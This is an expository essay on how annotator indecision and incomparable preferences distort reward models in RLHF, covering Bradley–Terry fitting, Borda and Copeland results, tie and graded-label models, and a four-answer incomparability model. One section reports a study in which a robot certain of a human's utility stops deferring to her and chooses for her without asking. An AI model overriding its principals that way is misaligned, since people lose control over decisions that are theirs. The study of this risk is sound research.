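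Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach indecision to four smaller open models by fine-tuning them on 3,960 human decisions, 30 from each of 132 people who could choose to flip a coin. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy in predicting the same people's other answers, about as accurate as a simple neural network trained only on that data. The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin flip, which none of them had done before fine-tuning.

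When the fine-tuned models chose to flip a coin, the person had chosen a patient more than 60% of the time. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. If, for every pair, 30% of people chose the coin, a model that chose it at random 30% of the time would be wrong in 70% of its coin answers and miss 70% of the human ones. By that standard, the models had learned to express indecision but had learned little about which cases make a particular person undecided.

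## What the standard model learns from undecided comparisons

If neither people nor language models report their indecision, undecided comparisons enter the training data as ordinary wins and losses. The argument that they undermine reward models has four steps:

1. People have no settled preference between some pairs of responses.
2. A forced choice records a preference anyway.
3. The Bradley–Terry model turns the frequencies of these choices into differences in score.
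4. Training makes the language model act on those differences.

If every step holds, the finished chatbot favours some responses because of preferences that nobody has.

An epistemicist would reword the first step, but the argument holds either way, because an annotator who can't tell which response is better must still pick one. How often this happens is uncertain, because the 30% rate of coin flips in the kidney experiment doesn't carry over to chatbot replies. But we can work out how an undecided comparison affects the scores.

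### How undecided people choose

One objection to the second step is that a forced choice is informative even when the annotator hesitates. Whether it is depends on how she chooses when undecided. In the earlier example of the bereaved user, reply A is warm, reply B is informative, and A+ is A with a helpline number. Suppose annotators are undecided between A and B, and also between A+ and B.

If annotators are undecided between A and B, and between A+ and B, and flip a coin each time, A and A+ each beat B half the time. Nearly everyone can see that A+ is better than A, so A+ might beat A 90% of the time, with mistakes accounting for the rest. The coin flips contain no information about how close A+ came to being clearly better than B.

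Annotators might instead choose a weighting of warmth against information each time they compare two responses, which Benavoli and colleagues suggest as one way people choose between incomparable options. In the earlier example, where the weight on warmth is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, annotators would choose A+ over B 75% of the time. These choices do carry graded information, because they show that A+ is better on three-quarters of the acceptable weightings.

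Real annotators may do neither. In the kidney experiment, undecided people who had to choose seem to have leaned towards the more popular patient, which coin-flipping would not produce. This shared lean could reflect a weak preference or a habit for breaking ties. Such habits can bias the reward model because they don't average out as random choices do. Suppose annotators are undecided in 30% of comparisons and always choose the longer reply in those cases, while length makes no difference to their other choices. The longer reply then wins 65% of the time, and the reward model learns to add 0.62 points for being longer. A habit of picking the reply on the left would not cause this kind of bias if developers randomised the order.

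### Fitting scores to the choices

Suppose developers collect equal numbers of the three comparisons from annotators who flip coins when undecided. No set of scores matches the results, because the even splits require A and A+ to have the same score as B, but A+ beats A 90% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are therefore a compromise, which we can calculate because the best fit makes each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

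For every one comparison of each pair, A wins 0.5 against B and 0.1 against A+, or 0.6 in total. B wins 1.0 and A+ wins 1.4. Setting B's score to zero, the scores of A and A+ are −x and x by symmetry, and x must satisfy:

σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.4

The solution is x = 0.576, so the scores are about −0.58 for A, 0 for B and 0.58 for A+. The same method gives −0.42, 0 and 1.75 if annotators draw a weight at random.

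| Comparison | Coin flips: actual | Coin flips: predicted | Random weights: actual | Random weights: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% | 75% | 85% |
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% | 100% | 90% |

The model gets all three rates wrong under either way of answering. For the coin-flippers, it underestimates their one preference, for A+ over A, and predicts a preference for A+ over B that they don't have. It also scores A below B, although annotators split evenly between the two, because A was compared with an improved version of itself and B was not.

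Adding B+, an equally improved version of B, removes this last distortion. If developers compare all six pairs equally often, A and B get the same score, and so do A+ and B+. But the gap between A+ and B grows from 0.58 to 0.85. The model predicts that A+ will beat each of A and B 70% of the time, the average of the true rates, 90% and 50%.

A larger neural network would not solve this problem. The fit already allows each reply to have any score, and it fails because each reply has only one score.

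The effect on the language model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With the three-reply scores, training multiplies the odds of A+ against B by about 1.8 at β = 1 and by about 317 at β = 0.1. A language model that initially gave the three replies equally often would give A+ 99.7% of the time after training at β = 0.1, even though annotators had split evenly between A+ and B.

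### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a theorem about what these compromises have in common. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, her instructions, the day of the week and random errors of judgement. The weight an undecided annotator settles on for a single comparison also fits this definition.

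They prove that the Bradley–Terry model combines choices from different hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against all the responses:

BC(a) = average over every response b of P(a chosen over b)

One response gets a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. It also includes a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. If we ignore this penalty, the result follows from the property used above, that predicted wins must equal actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. In the coin-flip example, A, B and A+ win 30%, 50% and 70% of their comparisons, so A+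 scores higher than B even though it is never preferred to B.

Sometimes this is a sensible way to combine choices. Suppose each response has an average utility across contexts, and the hidden context adds an independent random error to each response's utility, drawn from the same distribution. Under mild conditions on the errors, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average utility. This result applies to annotators who are merely noisy, but not to the annotator with an imprecise weight. Her errors are not independent, because a higher weight on warmth raises A and A+ together and lowers B. A and B both average 5.5 points for her, yet the three-reply fit places A below B.

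The learned order can also differ from the order of average utilities because the Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from "Distributional Preference Learning", a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. If including the information lowers utility by one point for each of 80 students and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20, the average gain is 3.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

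The researchers tested the effect of an unrecorded criterion on real data. They used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then scored pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the model trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. However, the harmlessness model was only about as accurate as chance at judging helpfulness, matching annotators' choices in 49.5% of helpfulness comparisons, against 68.2% for the combined model.

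These annotators may have had clear preferences under their instructions, so the experiment measures the harm from merging two criteria, not the harm from indecision. But a single annotator who reads "better" as "more helpful" on one pair and "safer" on the next would produce the same record.

### The mix of comparisons

The Borda result requires developers to compare every pair equally often, which they rarely do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse the general case. They show that the training loss, averaged over the data, has two parts:

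loss = constant + weighted average of D(actual choice rate, predicted choice rate)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two choice rates for the same pair, and each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. When no scores match all the rates, training finds the scores that come closest by this measure. It prioritises fitting common pairs over rare ones.

The coin-flip example shows how much this can matter. The annotators behave the same way in every row of the table, and only the mix of comparisons changes.

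| Comparisons collected | Predicted A+ over A (actual 90%) | Predicted A+ over B (actual 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all three | 76% | 64% |
| Ten times as many of A+ against A | 88% | 73% |
| Ten times as many of each pair with B | 57% | 53% |

No mix of clear and undecided comparisons lets the model fit both the preference for A+ over A and the lack of one between A+ and B. If developers mostly collect undecided comparisons, the model learns almost no preference for A+ over A. If they mostly collect the clear comparison, it learns that preference well but also learns a stronger false preference for A+ over B.

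Pukdee and colleagues also explain that the Bradley–Terry model can match the choice rates exactly if the same rates could arise from drawing each comparison's winner from a pool of good responses and, independently, its loser from a pool of bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the good pool to its share of the bad pool. They warn that the model may fit poorly when someone makes the better response by editing the worse one. A+ is such an edit of A, so the standard model is likely to do a poor job of representing the small improvements that would let researchers detect incomparability.

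### When each pair has one label

A defender could object that all this concerns frequencies, whereas developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this practice helps explain why the method works so well. They consider the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response by a majority but that the Borda count can fail to rank first. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, which averages 70%, so the reward model scores B higher than A.

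Xiao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if exactly one person labels each pair. Each comparison is then a complete win or loss. With n responses, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda count. If the labels imply a full ranking without cycles, the reward model recovers that ranking too.

But the theorem concerns the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to each of three other responses, and a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. The chance that A wins all three of its comparisons is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

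Undecided comparisons weaken the guarantee further. Xiao and colleagues assume that every labeller strictly prefers one response, and allow ties to be broken arbitrarily. If annotators are undecided among four responses and flip a coin for each of the six pairs, there is a 50% chance that one response wins all three of its comparisons. If a single undecided annotator has to rank all four, one response always comes first. In either case, the theorem guarantees that the winning response gets the top score, although it won only by luck.

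The theorem also treats each response separately, whereas a real reward model pools similar pairs, so frequencies matter again.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with a single majority verdict. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat (Copeland's rule), so a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other, always comes first. This makes things worse for undecided pairs, because a 51–49 split becomes as firm as a unanimous vote. The 75% rate for A+ over B also becomes a plain win, losing the graded information it carried. Exact ties drop out of their calculation, but an odd number of labellers choosing at random can never produce a tie.

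### Does it matter which option the model favours?

A different reply to the fourth step is that if neither A+ nor B is better, a chatbot that always gives A+ makes a permissible choice. Spurious scores would then be harmless, because they only decide between responses when neither is better and the chatbot has to give one of them.

If developers compare every pair of replies equally often, the reward model may add preferences, but it won't reverse a clear one. This assumes that clear preferences are transitive, and that annotators follow them at a fixed rate above 50% and flip coins otherwise. If A+ is clearly better than A, then it clearly beats every reply that A clearly beats, and any reply that clearly beats A+ also clearly beats A. A+ therefore does at least as well as A against every third reply, and since it also wins most of its comparisons with A, it has the higher Borda count.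 A fixed ranking also prevents the drift in Broome's example, where someone gives up B+ for A and then A for plain B.

The guarantee fails when developers leave out some pairs. Let A− be a version of A with one useful suggestion removed, so that A+ is better than A and A is better than A−, while B is undecided against all three. Suppose developers collect only these comparisons:

- A+ against B, which splits evenly
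- B against A−, which splits evenly
- A against A−, which A wins 90% of the time

The Bradley–Terry model can match these results exactly by giving A+, B and A− the same score and A a score 2.20 points higher. It therefore predicts that A will beat A+ 90% of the time, when annotators would choose A+. The error arises because the model treats two undecided comparisons as evidence of equality, which together falsely imply that A+ and A− are equally good. Drawing weights at random wouldn't help, because A would then beat A− every time and its score would rise without limit.

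If developers also compare A+ with A as often as the other pairs, and A+ wins 90% of the time, the model correctly ranks A+ above A. A network might learn this order without that comparison, by learning from other prompts that helpline numbers are useful. But the example shows that answers to undecided comparisons can make the model misrank other pairs where people have a clear preference. This is a harm even if the choice between A+ and B doesn't matter.

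Whether favouring one reply is harmless also depends on why the annotator hesitated. If she was indifferent, it does no harm. If she hesitated because she didn't know whether a relative was arranging the funeral, a chatbot that always gives the warm reply fails every user who has to arrange it alone. And if the even split came from two groups with firm and opposite views, always giving A+ ignores one of them. A developer who treats the preference as harmless is therefore assuming that the annotators were indifferent, which the labels can't confirm.

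Choices that are harmless individually may add up to a harmful pattern. A warm reply to a grieving user may be as good as an informative one. But if a chatbot used by millions almost stops giving informative replies, the effect is much larger, and the cause may be a habit among annotators, such as picking the longer text when they are undecided.

### Hesitation that looks like error

A system that learns from forced choices may also draw wrong conclusions about the person who made them. Benavoli and colleagues argued this in December 2025 using a model called the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but must learn it from her past choices. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or leave the decision to her, in which case she can let it proceed or switch it off.

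If the human always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to her than by deciding itself. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is uncertain of her utility may still defer, but one that is certain never does best by deferring, because it expects to choose better than she would. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best estimate of the human's utility from 30 noisy choices never deferred.

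If a rational person reverses a forced choice between incomparable options, a robot that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as a mistake. For example, the fitted scores above put A+ 0.58 points above B and predict that she will choose B 36% of the time. A robot certain of these scores would calculate that letting her decide loses about 0.21 points on average, so it would give her A+ without asking, even though she prefers neither option.

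A person with a single utility function who fails to notice a small difference between two options could choose the worse one when forced to pick. But if she has several competing utility functions, there may be no better option, so Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be able to represent incomplete preferences.

That conclusion is stronger than the game requires if the aim is only to keep humans in control. By their own results, a robot that is uncertain enough about her utility may leave the decision to her even if it thinks she makes mistakes. An ordinary chatbot doesn't carry out this calculation, so the argument identifies a risk for systems that act on learned preferences rather than describing how current ones behave. It does show why adding noise to the model is an incomplete remedy, since the robot will still assume there was a right answer.

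### Measured effects of unreliable labels

Most experiments on bad preference data assume that each comparison has a correct answer. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They then used it to label pairs of responses, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a language model on the result. The language model had 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They measured success by how often the trained model's response scored higher than the original model's.

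When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%, when the labels were completely random. It made little difference whether the errors fell on pairs at random or mostly on pairs with similar scores.

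If annotators flip a coin on 30% of pairs, and each flip has a 50% chance of being wrong, the flips will make 15% of all labels wrong. According to these results, that would do little damage. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model did not help and sometimes made things worse, presumably because it weakens the effect of good labels as well as bad ones. Removing the pairs on which the labelling model was least confident worked better for some kinds of noise.

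In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated ambiguous labels more directly, using an artificial task with two possible actions and a known true reward for each. They made between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by replacing the true probability of choosing one action with a random value from 40% to 60%. Regret, the true reward lost by following the learned scores, rose and became more variable as that share grew.

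They also prove a bound that helps to explain why clear preferences are valuable:

regret ≤ constant × (squared error in the scores)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best action's chance of winning is rarely close to 50%. Ignoring the constant, if the squared error is 0.001, the right-hand side is about 0.1 when α is near 0 and about 0.001 when α is near 1. The same error in the scores can therefore do much more harm when preferences are unclear. Luo and colleagues take their results to support filtering out ambiguous comparisons.

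However, random label noise differs from indeterminacy. In both studies, every pair has a right answer, and a bad label hides it. Luo and colleagues made labels ambiguous regardless of how far apart the true rewards were, so in many of their "ambiguous" pairs one action was much better. Gao and colleagues also count as noise the 19% to 37% of crowd workers' judgements that disagreed with the ground truth in an earlier study. If some of those pairs have no right answer, the workers were not wrong about them. When an annotator is undecided between A+ and B, neither label is an error, and there is no true reward from which to calculate regret. A test of indeterminacy would have to check whether the reward model keeps the clear preference for A+ over A without adding one for A+ over B.

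A synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues comes closer, because it contains no wrong labels but includes choice rates that no set of scores can fit. They started with rates for 16 items that followed the Bradley–Terry model, then altered them so that no scores could match them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original rates. For the altered rates it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores came just as close to the best fit. With preferences like these, collecting more comparisons makes the learned scores more precise, but they still mispredict the choices.

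## Ties, graded answers and "cannot compare" as labels

When annotators must pick a winner, their hesitation is recorded as a win or a loss. Developers could instead allow answers such as "equal", "slightly better" or "cannot decide", but they would then need a rule for how each answer changes the scores. Any such rule depends on an assumption about why annotators give that answer. A rule that works for an annotator who is indifferent between two replies can produce the wrong scores for one who finds them incomparable.

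### Adding a tie to the Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson proposed another extension in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) apply both to language models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper thought that some judges can't perceive small differences. In their model, a judge declares a tie unless the difference she perceives exceeds a threshold, which makes it a noisy version of Luce's semiorder. If λ(A) and λ(B) are the strengths of two responses, meaning the exponentials of their scores, the rule is:

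P(A wins) = λ(A) / (λ(A) + ν λ(B))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ(A) λ(B) / [(λ(A) + ν λ(B)) × (λ(B) + ν λ(A))]

The parameter ν is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. When ν = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In terms of scores, the probability that A wins is σ(r(A) − r(B) − ln ν), so the threshold is ln ν.

Suppose ν is 2. If the scores are equal, A and B each win with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, which leaves one third for a tie. If A scores 1 point higher, its strength is 2.72 times B's. A wins with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 2), or 57.6%, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 2.72), or 15.5%, and they tie 26.9% of the time.

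Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. Under Rao and Kupper's rule it doesn't: in the example, A wins 3.7 times as often as B. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. His formulas are:

P(A wins) = λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B) + ν √(λ(A) λ(B)))

P(tie) = ν √(λ(A) λ(B)) / (λ(A) + λ(B) + ν √(λ(A) λ(B)))

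Here ν is at least zero, and setting it to zero removes ties. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν in place of ν, which only rescales the parameter.) The table compares the two models, with parameters that make all three outcomes equally likely when the scores are equal.

| Lead of A over B | Rao–Kupper, ν = 2: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson, ν = 1: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
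| 1 | 57.6% / 26.9% / 15.5% | 50.6% / 30.7% / 18.6% |
| 3 | 90.9% / 6.6% / 2.4% | 78.6% / 17.5% / 3.9% |

In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so each tie in the training data pulls the two scores together. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the strength of this pull equals the higher-scored response's predicted win rate minus its predicted loss rate, which is 0.42 when the scores differ by 1 point.

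### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It scores a response as β × ln(new probability / reference probability), so the score is higher the more training has raised the response's probability. Chen and colleagues replace DPO's Bradley–Terry rule with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson rule, so that a tie has its own loss.

Developers have often discarded pairs of similar responses. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, did this, and that the developers of Qwen2 trained on the most and least preferred of several responses.

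To test whether ties are useful, Chen and colleagues trained models to translate and to summarise. For translation, a model with 7 billion parameters produced 32 translations of each sentence, which were scored by the automatic metric BLEURT. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained a model with DPO, then marked as tied the pair of summaries for each post that this model scored most closely.

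Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response labelled as the winner, lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. Models trained with either tie rule performed about as well as models trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

Discarding ties can make a model overconfident about nearly equal answers. At β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave new pairs of tied translations an average score gap of 0.7, but the gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 amounts to near-certainty, so the model strongly preferred one translation in most pairs that BLEURT scored almost equally. With ties and the Rao–Kupper rule, the average gap was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. This model classified 71.7% of the tied pairs correctly, against 33.1% for the model trained on clear pairs, but it was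 less accurate on clear pairs, at 74.5% against 87.1%.

A metric or a model selected these pairs because the two replies had close scores on a single scale, which is the situation both tie rules assume. No annotator called any of the pairs a tie. The experiments support keeping near-equal pairs, but they don't test what happens when someone can't choose between two very different replies.

### Graded answers

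Annotators can also rate how much better the chosen response is. Llama 3's annotators could answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers then merged the top two levels and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues propose turning every answer into a number z between 0 and 1. With five answers, "better" could be 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. The loss for comparing A with B is:

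loss = −z ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

When the labels are only 0 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A label of 0.5 treats ties as the 2017 robot experiments did. Unlike the tie models, this loss needs no extra parameter. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to predict how often people will declare a tie, since its purpose is to guide later training.

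The method relies on a "wisdom of the crowd" assumption, which is that the average label for each pair must equal the share of the population that considers A better. The name comes from Francis Galton's report on a competition to guess an ox's weight, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. If "better" counts as 1 and "same" as 0.5, and 80% of people think A is better, annotators with three possible answers could satisfy the assumption by answering "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

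If the assumption holds, finer answers lead to the same scores in the long run, with less noise. In the 80% example, the variance of a label is 0.16 with two answers and 0.06 with the three answers just described. Liu and colleagues prove that any set of graded answers that meets the assumption is at least as good as binary answers on a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

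"Slightly better" has to describe how many people would agree here, but annotators may use it in its ordinary sense, to describe the size of a difference. If two replies are identical except for a typing error, an annotator may call the clean one "slightly better" although nearly everyone would choose it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That makes the label's meaning exact, but annotators then have to estimate how many other people would prefer each response.

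The assumption also requires that adding an answer option leaves the average unchanged. But the average changed in the kidney survey, because undecided people seem to have favoured the more popular patient when they had to choose.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to generate labels with two, three or five levels for the same pairs, then trained two smaller reward models on them. They also trained the smaller models on the large model's exact probabilities, which a developer could never get from individual annotators. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public test whose examples differ from the training data.

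| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle answer. The labels made little difference on pairs similar to the training data, where all the models scored between 93% and 94%.

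Another experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. On RewardBench, the larger model's accuracy was 83.2% without ties, 84.9% with 25% ties and 82.4% with 75% ties. The smaller model's accuracy varied between 75.5% and 77.5% with no clear pattern. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than chance, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

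Ties had a much larger effect on how well the models predicted preference rates. For the larger model, the loss measured against the exact probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. Since accuracy changed so little, the ties probably helped mainly by preventing extreme scores. But the simulated labels satisfied the crowd assumption by design, so these results don't show that human answers would satisfy it.

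### Why "cannot decide" is not a tie

A developer who has only a tie rule may record "cannot decide" as a tie, which treats indecision as evidence that the two scores are close. That may be correct when an annotator can't perceive a difference, but it is misleading when the annotator finds the replies incomparable, for example because one is warm and the other is informative.

Suppose A and B are the warm and informative replies to the bereaved user, and A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions of them. Annotators always choose A+ over A and B+ over B, but always answer "cannot decide" when comparing a version of A with a version of B. If developers collect all six comparisons equally often and record "cannot decide" as a tie, the Rao–Kupper model gives A and B the same score, and gives A+ and B+ the same higher score. A+ then leads A and B by the same amount, so the model must predict the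 same answers for A+ versus A and A+ versus B, although annotators answered the two comparisons differently.

At ν = 2, the best-fitting lead is almost exactly 1 point. Each choice of A+ over A pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.42, and each tie between A+ and B pulls it down just as strongly.

| Comparison | What annotators answer | What the Rao–Kupper model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | Always A+ | 58% A+, 27% tie, 15% A |
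| A+ against B | Always "cannot decide" | 58% A+, 27% tie, 15% B |

A different ν changes these percentages but can't make the two rows differ. Graded labels have the same problem. If "cannot decide" counts as 0.5, the best-fitting lead is 1.10, and the model predicts that A+ will beat A 75% of the time and B just as often. Annotators who flipped coins when they couldn't decide would produce the same scores on average, so a tie button removes the noise of the coin flips but doesn't correct the distortion.

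Developers could discard these answers instead. The remaining data would show that A+ beats A and B+ beats B, but not how any version of A compares with any version of B. The reward model would still have to score all four, so the gap between its scores for A+ and B would depend on what it had learned from other pairs, and could be large.

### Incomparability as a fourth answer

Drago and colleagues let annotators choose from four answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. Each option being compared has a separate score for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. Annotators should usually call an option better if it leads on both objectives, and call the two options incomparable if each leads on one.

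For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each, with a negative number if it is behind. The model assigns every answer a level of support:

- Better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Worse: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Equal: a
- Incomparable: g × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + b

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its support, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four answers. The parameters a, b and g are α, β and γ in Drago and colleagues' notation. a and b set how readily the annotator answers "equal" and "incomparable" respectively, and g sets how strongly a conflict between objectives raises the support for "incomparable". With more objectives, "better" still uses half the sum of the leads, and "incomparable" uses the standard deviation of the leads multiplied by the square root of the number of objectives.

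If g = 1, a = 0.5, b = 0 and the leads are 2 and −2, "better" and "worse" both have support 0, "equal" has 0.5 and "incomparable" has 4/√2, or 2.83. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.92/20.57, or 82%.

| Leads on the two objectives | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
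| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

This model can represent the judgements that the tie models could not. Suppose warmth and information are scored from 0 to 100, with A at (80, 30), A+ at (85, 35) and B at (30, 80). A+ scores 5 higher than A on both, and the model predicts "better" 98% of the time. A+ scores 55 higher than B on warmth but 45 lower on information, and the model predicts "incomparable" almost every time.

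With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to Davidson's model. If the "equal" answer is also removed, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Support for "incomparable" depends on how unequal the leads are, even when both are positive. With the same settings, an option that leads by 10 on one objective and by 1 on the other gets "incomparable" 70% of the time, although it is better on both. Reducing g to 0.7 lowers this to 26%. Drago and colleagues show that "better" is always more likely than "incomparable" in such cases if g is below about 0.71 for two objectives. For three objectives, g must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. For four or more, no value of g meets both this condition and their other requirements.

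### Why training becomes harder

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap. Its graph is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable four-answer model has a convex loss for every answer. In a suitable model, the most likely answer is "equal" when there is no difference between the options, "better" or "worse" when one is far ahead on every objective, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on at least one objective.

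They attribute the result to symmetry, since swapping two incomparable options leaves them incomparable. For two objectives, we can derive a contradiction by supposing that every answer does have a convex loss. Consider only pairs in which the first option leads by x on one objective and trails by x on the other:

1. When x is far above or far below zero, "incomparable" must be the likeliest answer. Its probability therefore settles at a positive level in both directions, and so does its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability.
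2. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. So "incomparable" has the same probability, c, for every x.
3. At x = 0, "equal" must be likelier than "incomparable". The two can't add up to more than 1, so c is less than a half.
4. Far from zero, "equal" must be less likely than c, so its loss is higher there than at zero in both directions. A convex curve that rises in both directions rises without limit, so the probability of "equal" falls to zero at both ends.
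5. There, "better" and "worse" must share the remaining 1 − c, which is more than a half. Neither can be as likely as c, so each settles at a positive level, and by the reasoning in step 2 each is constant for every x.
6. "Equal" gets whatever probability is left, so it must be constant too. But it is the likeliest answer at x = 0 and falls to zero at both ends, which is a contradiction.

In the model of Drago and colleagues, only the "incomparable" labels cause the difficulty, because the losses for "better", "worse" and "equal" are all convex. Their bound on the error of an imperfectly trained model contains a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit whenever one exists, assuming that scores are linear in a fixed number of known features. For three, finding an efficient procedure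 remains an open problem. This matters less for a neural reward model, whose loss is not convex in its parameters even with ordinary comparisons.

### Choosing the number of objectives

The developer also has to decide how many scores the model should learn. With too few, it can't represent all the conflicts in the data and will rank some pairs that annotators find incomparable. Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows the number, because she decides which criteria matter and tells the annotators. She could instead choose the number by testing several on held-out data.

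That assumption is easier to defend for a self-driving car than for a chatbot. A helpful reply may need to be warm, informative, accurate, brief and cautious, and the guarantees weaken quickly as objectives are added. With two objectives, unlimited comparisons determine the separate scores, except for which score belongs to which objective and how widely the two diverge. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well, although the sum of the objectives can always be recovered. Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives. They illustrate the method in a small grid world, not on text.

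Drago and colleagues' model also assumes that annotators answer "incomparable" because objectives conflict. They acknowledge that missing information or an ambiguous question may also lead to this answer, but they set those cases aside. If an annotator can't choose because she doesn't know whether a relative is arranging the funeral, the model will attribute her answer to a conflict between warmth and information.

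### When reporting indecision helps

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers someone whose preferences an automated rule should follow, for example in choosing who receives a kidney. Internal pluralism means that this person judges the rule by several priorities that can conflict. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each option separately, without immediately subtracting one total from the other. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when choosing whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and similar, she is conflicted, as when choosing whether to save her mother or 1,000 strangers.

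Let s⁺ be the evidence for the first option and s⁻ the evidence for the second. The person is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold. Otherwise, she is conflicted if the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a fixed fraction of their sum.

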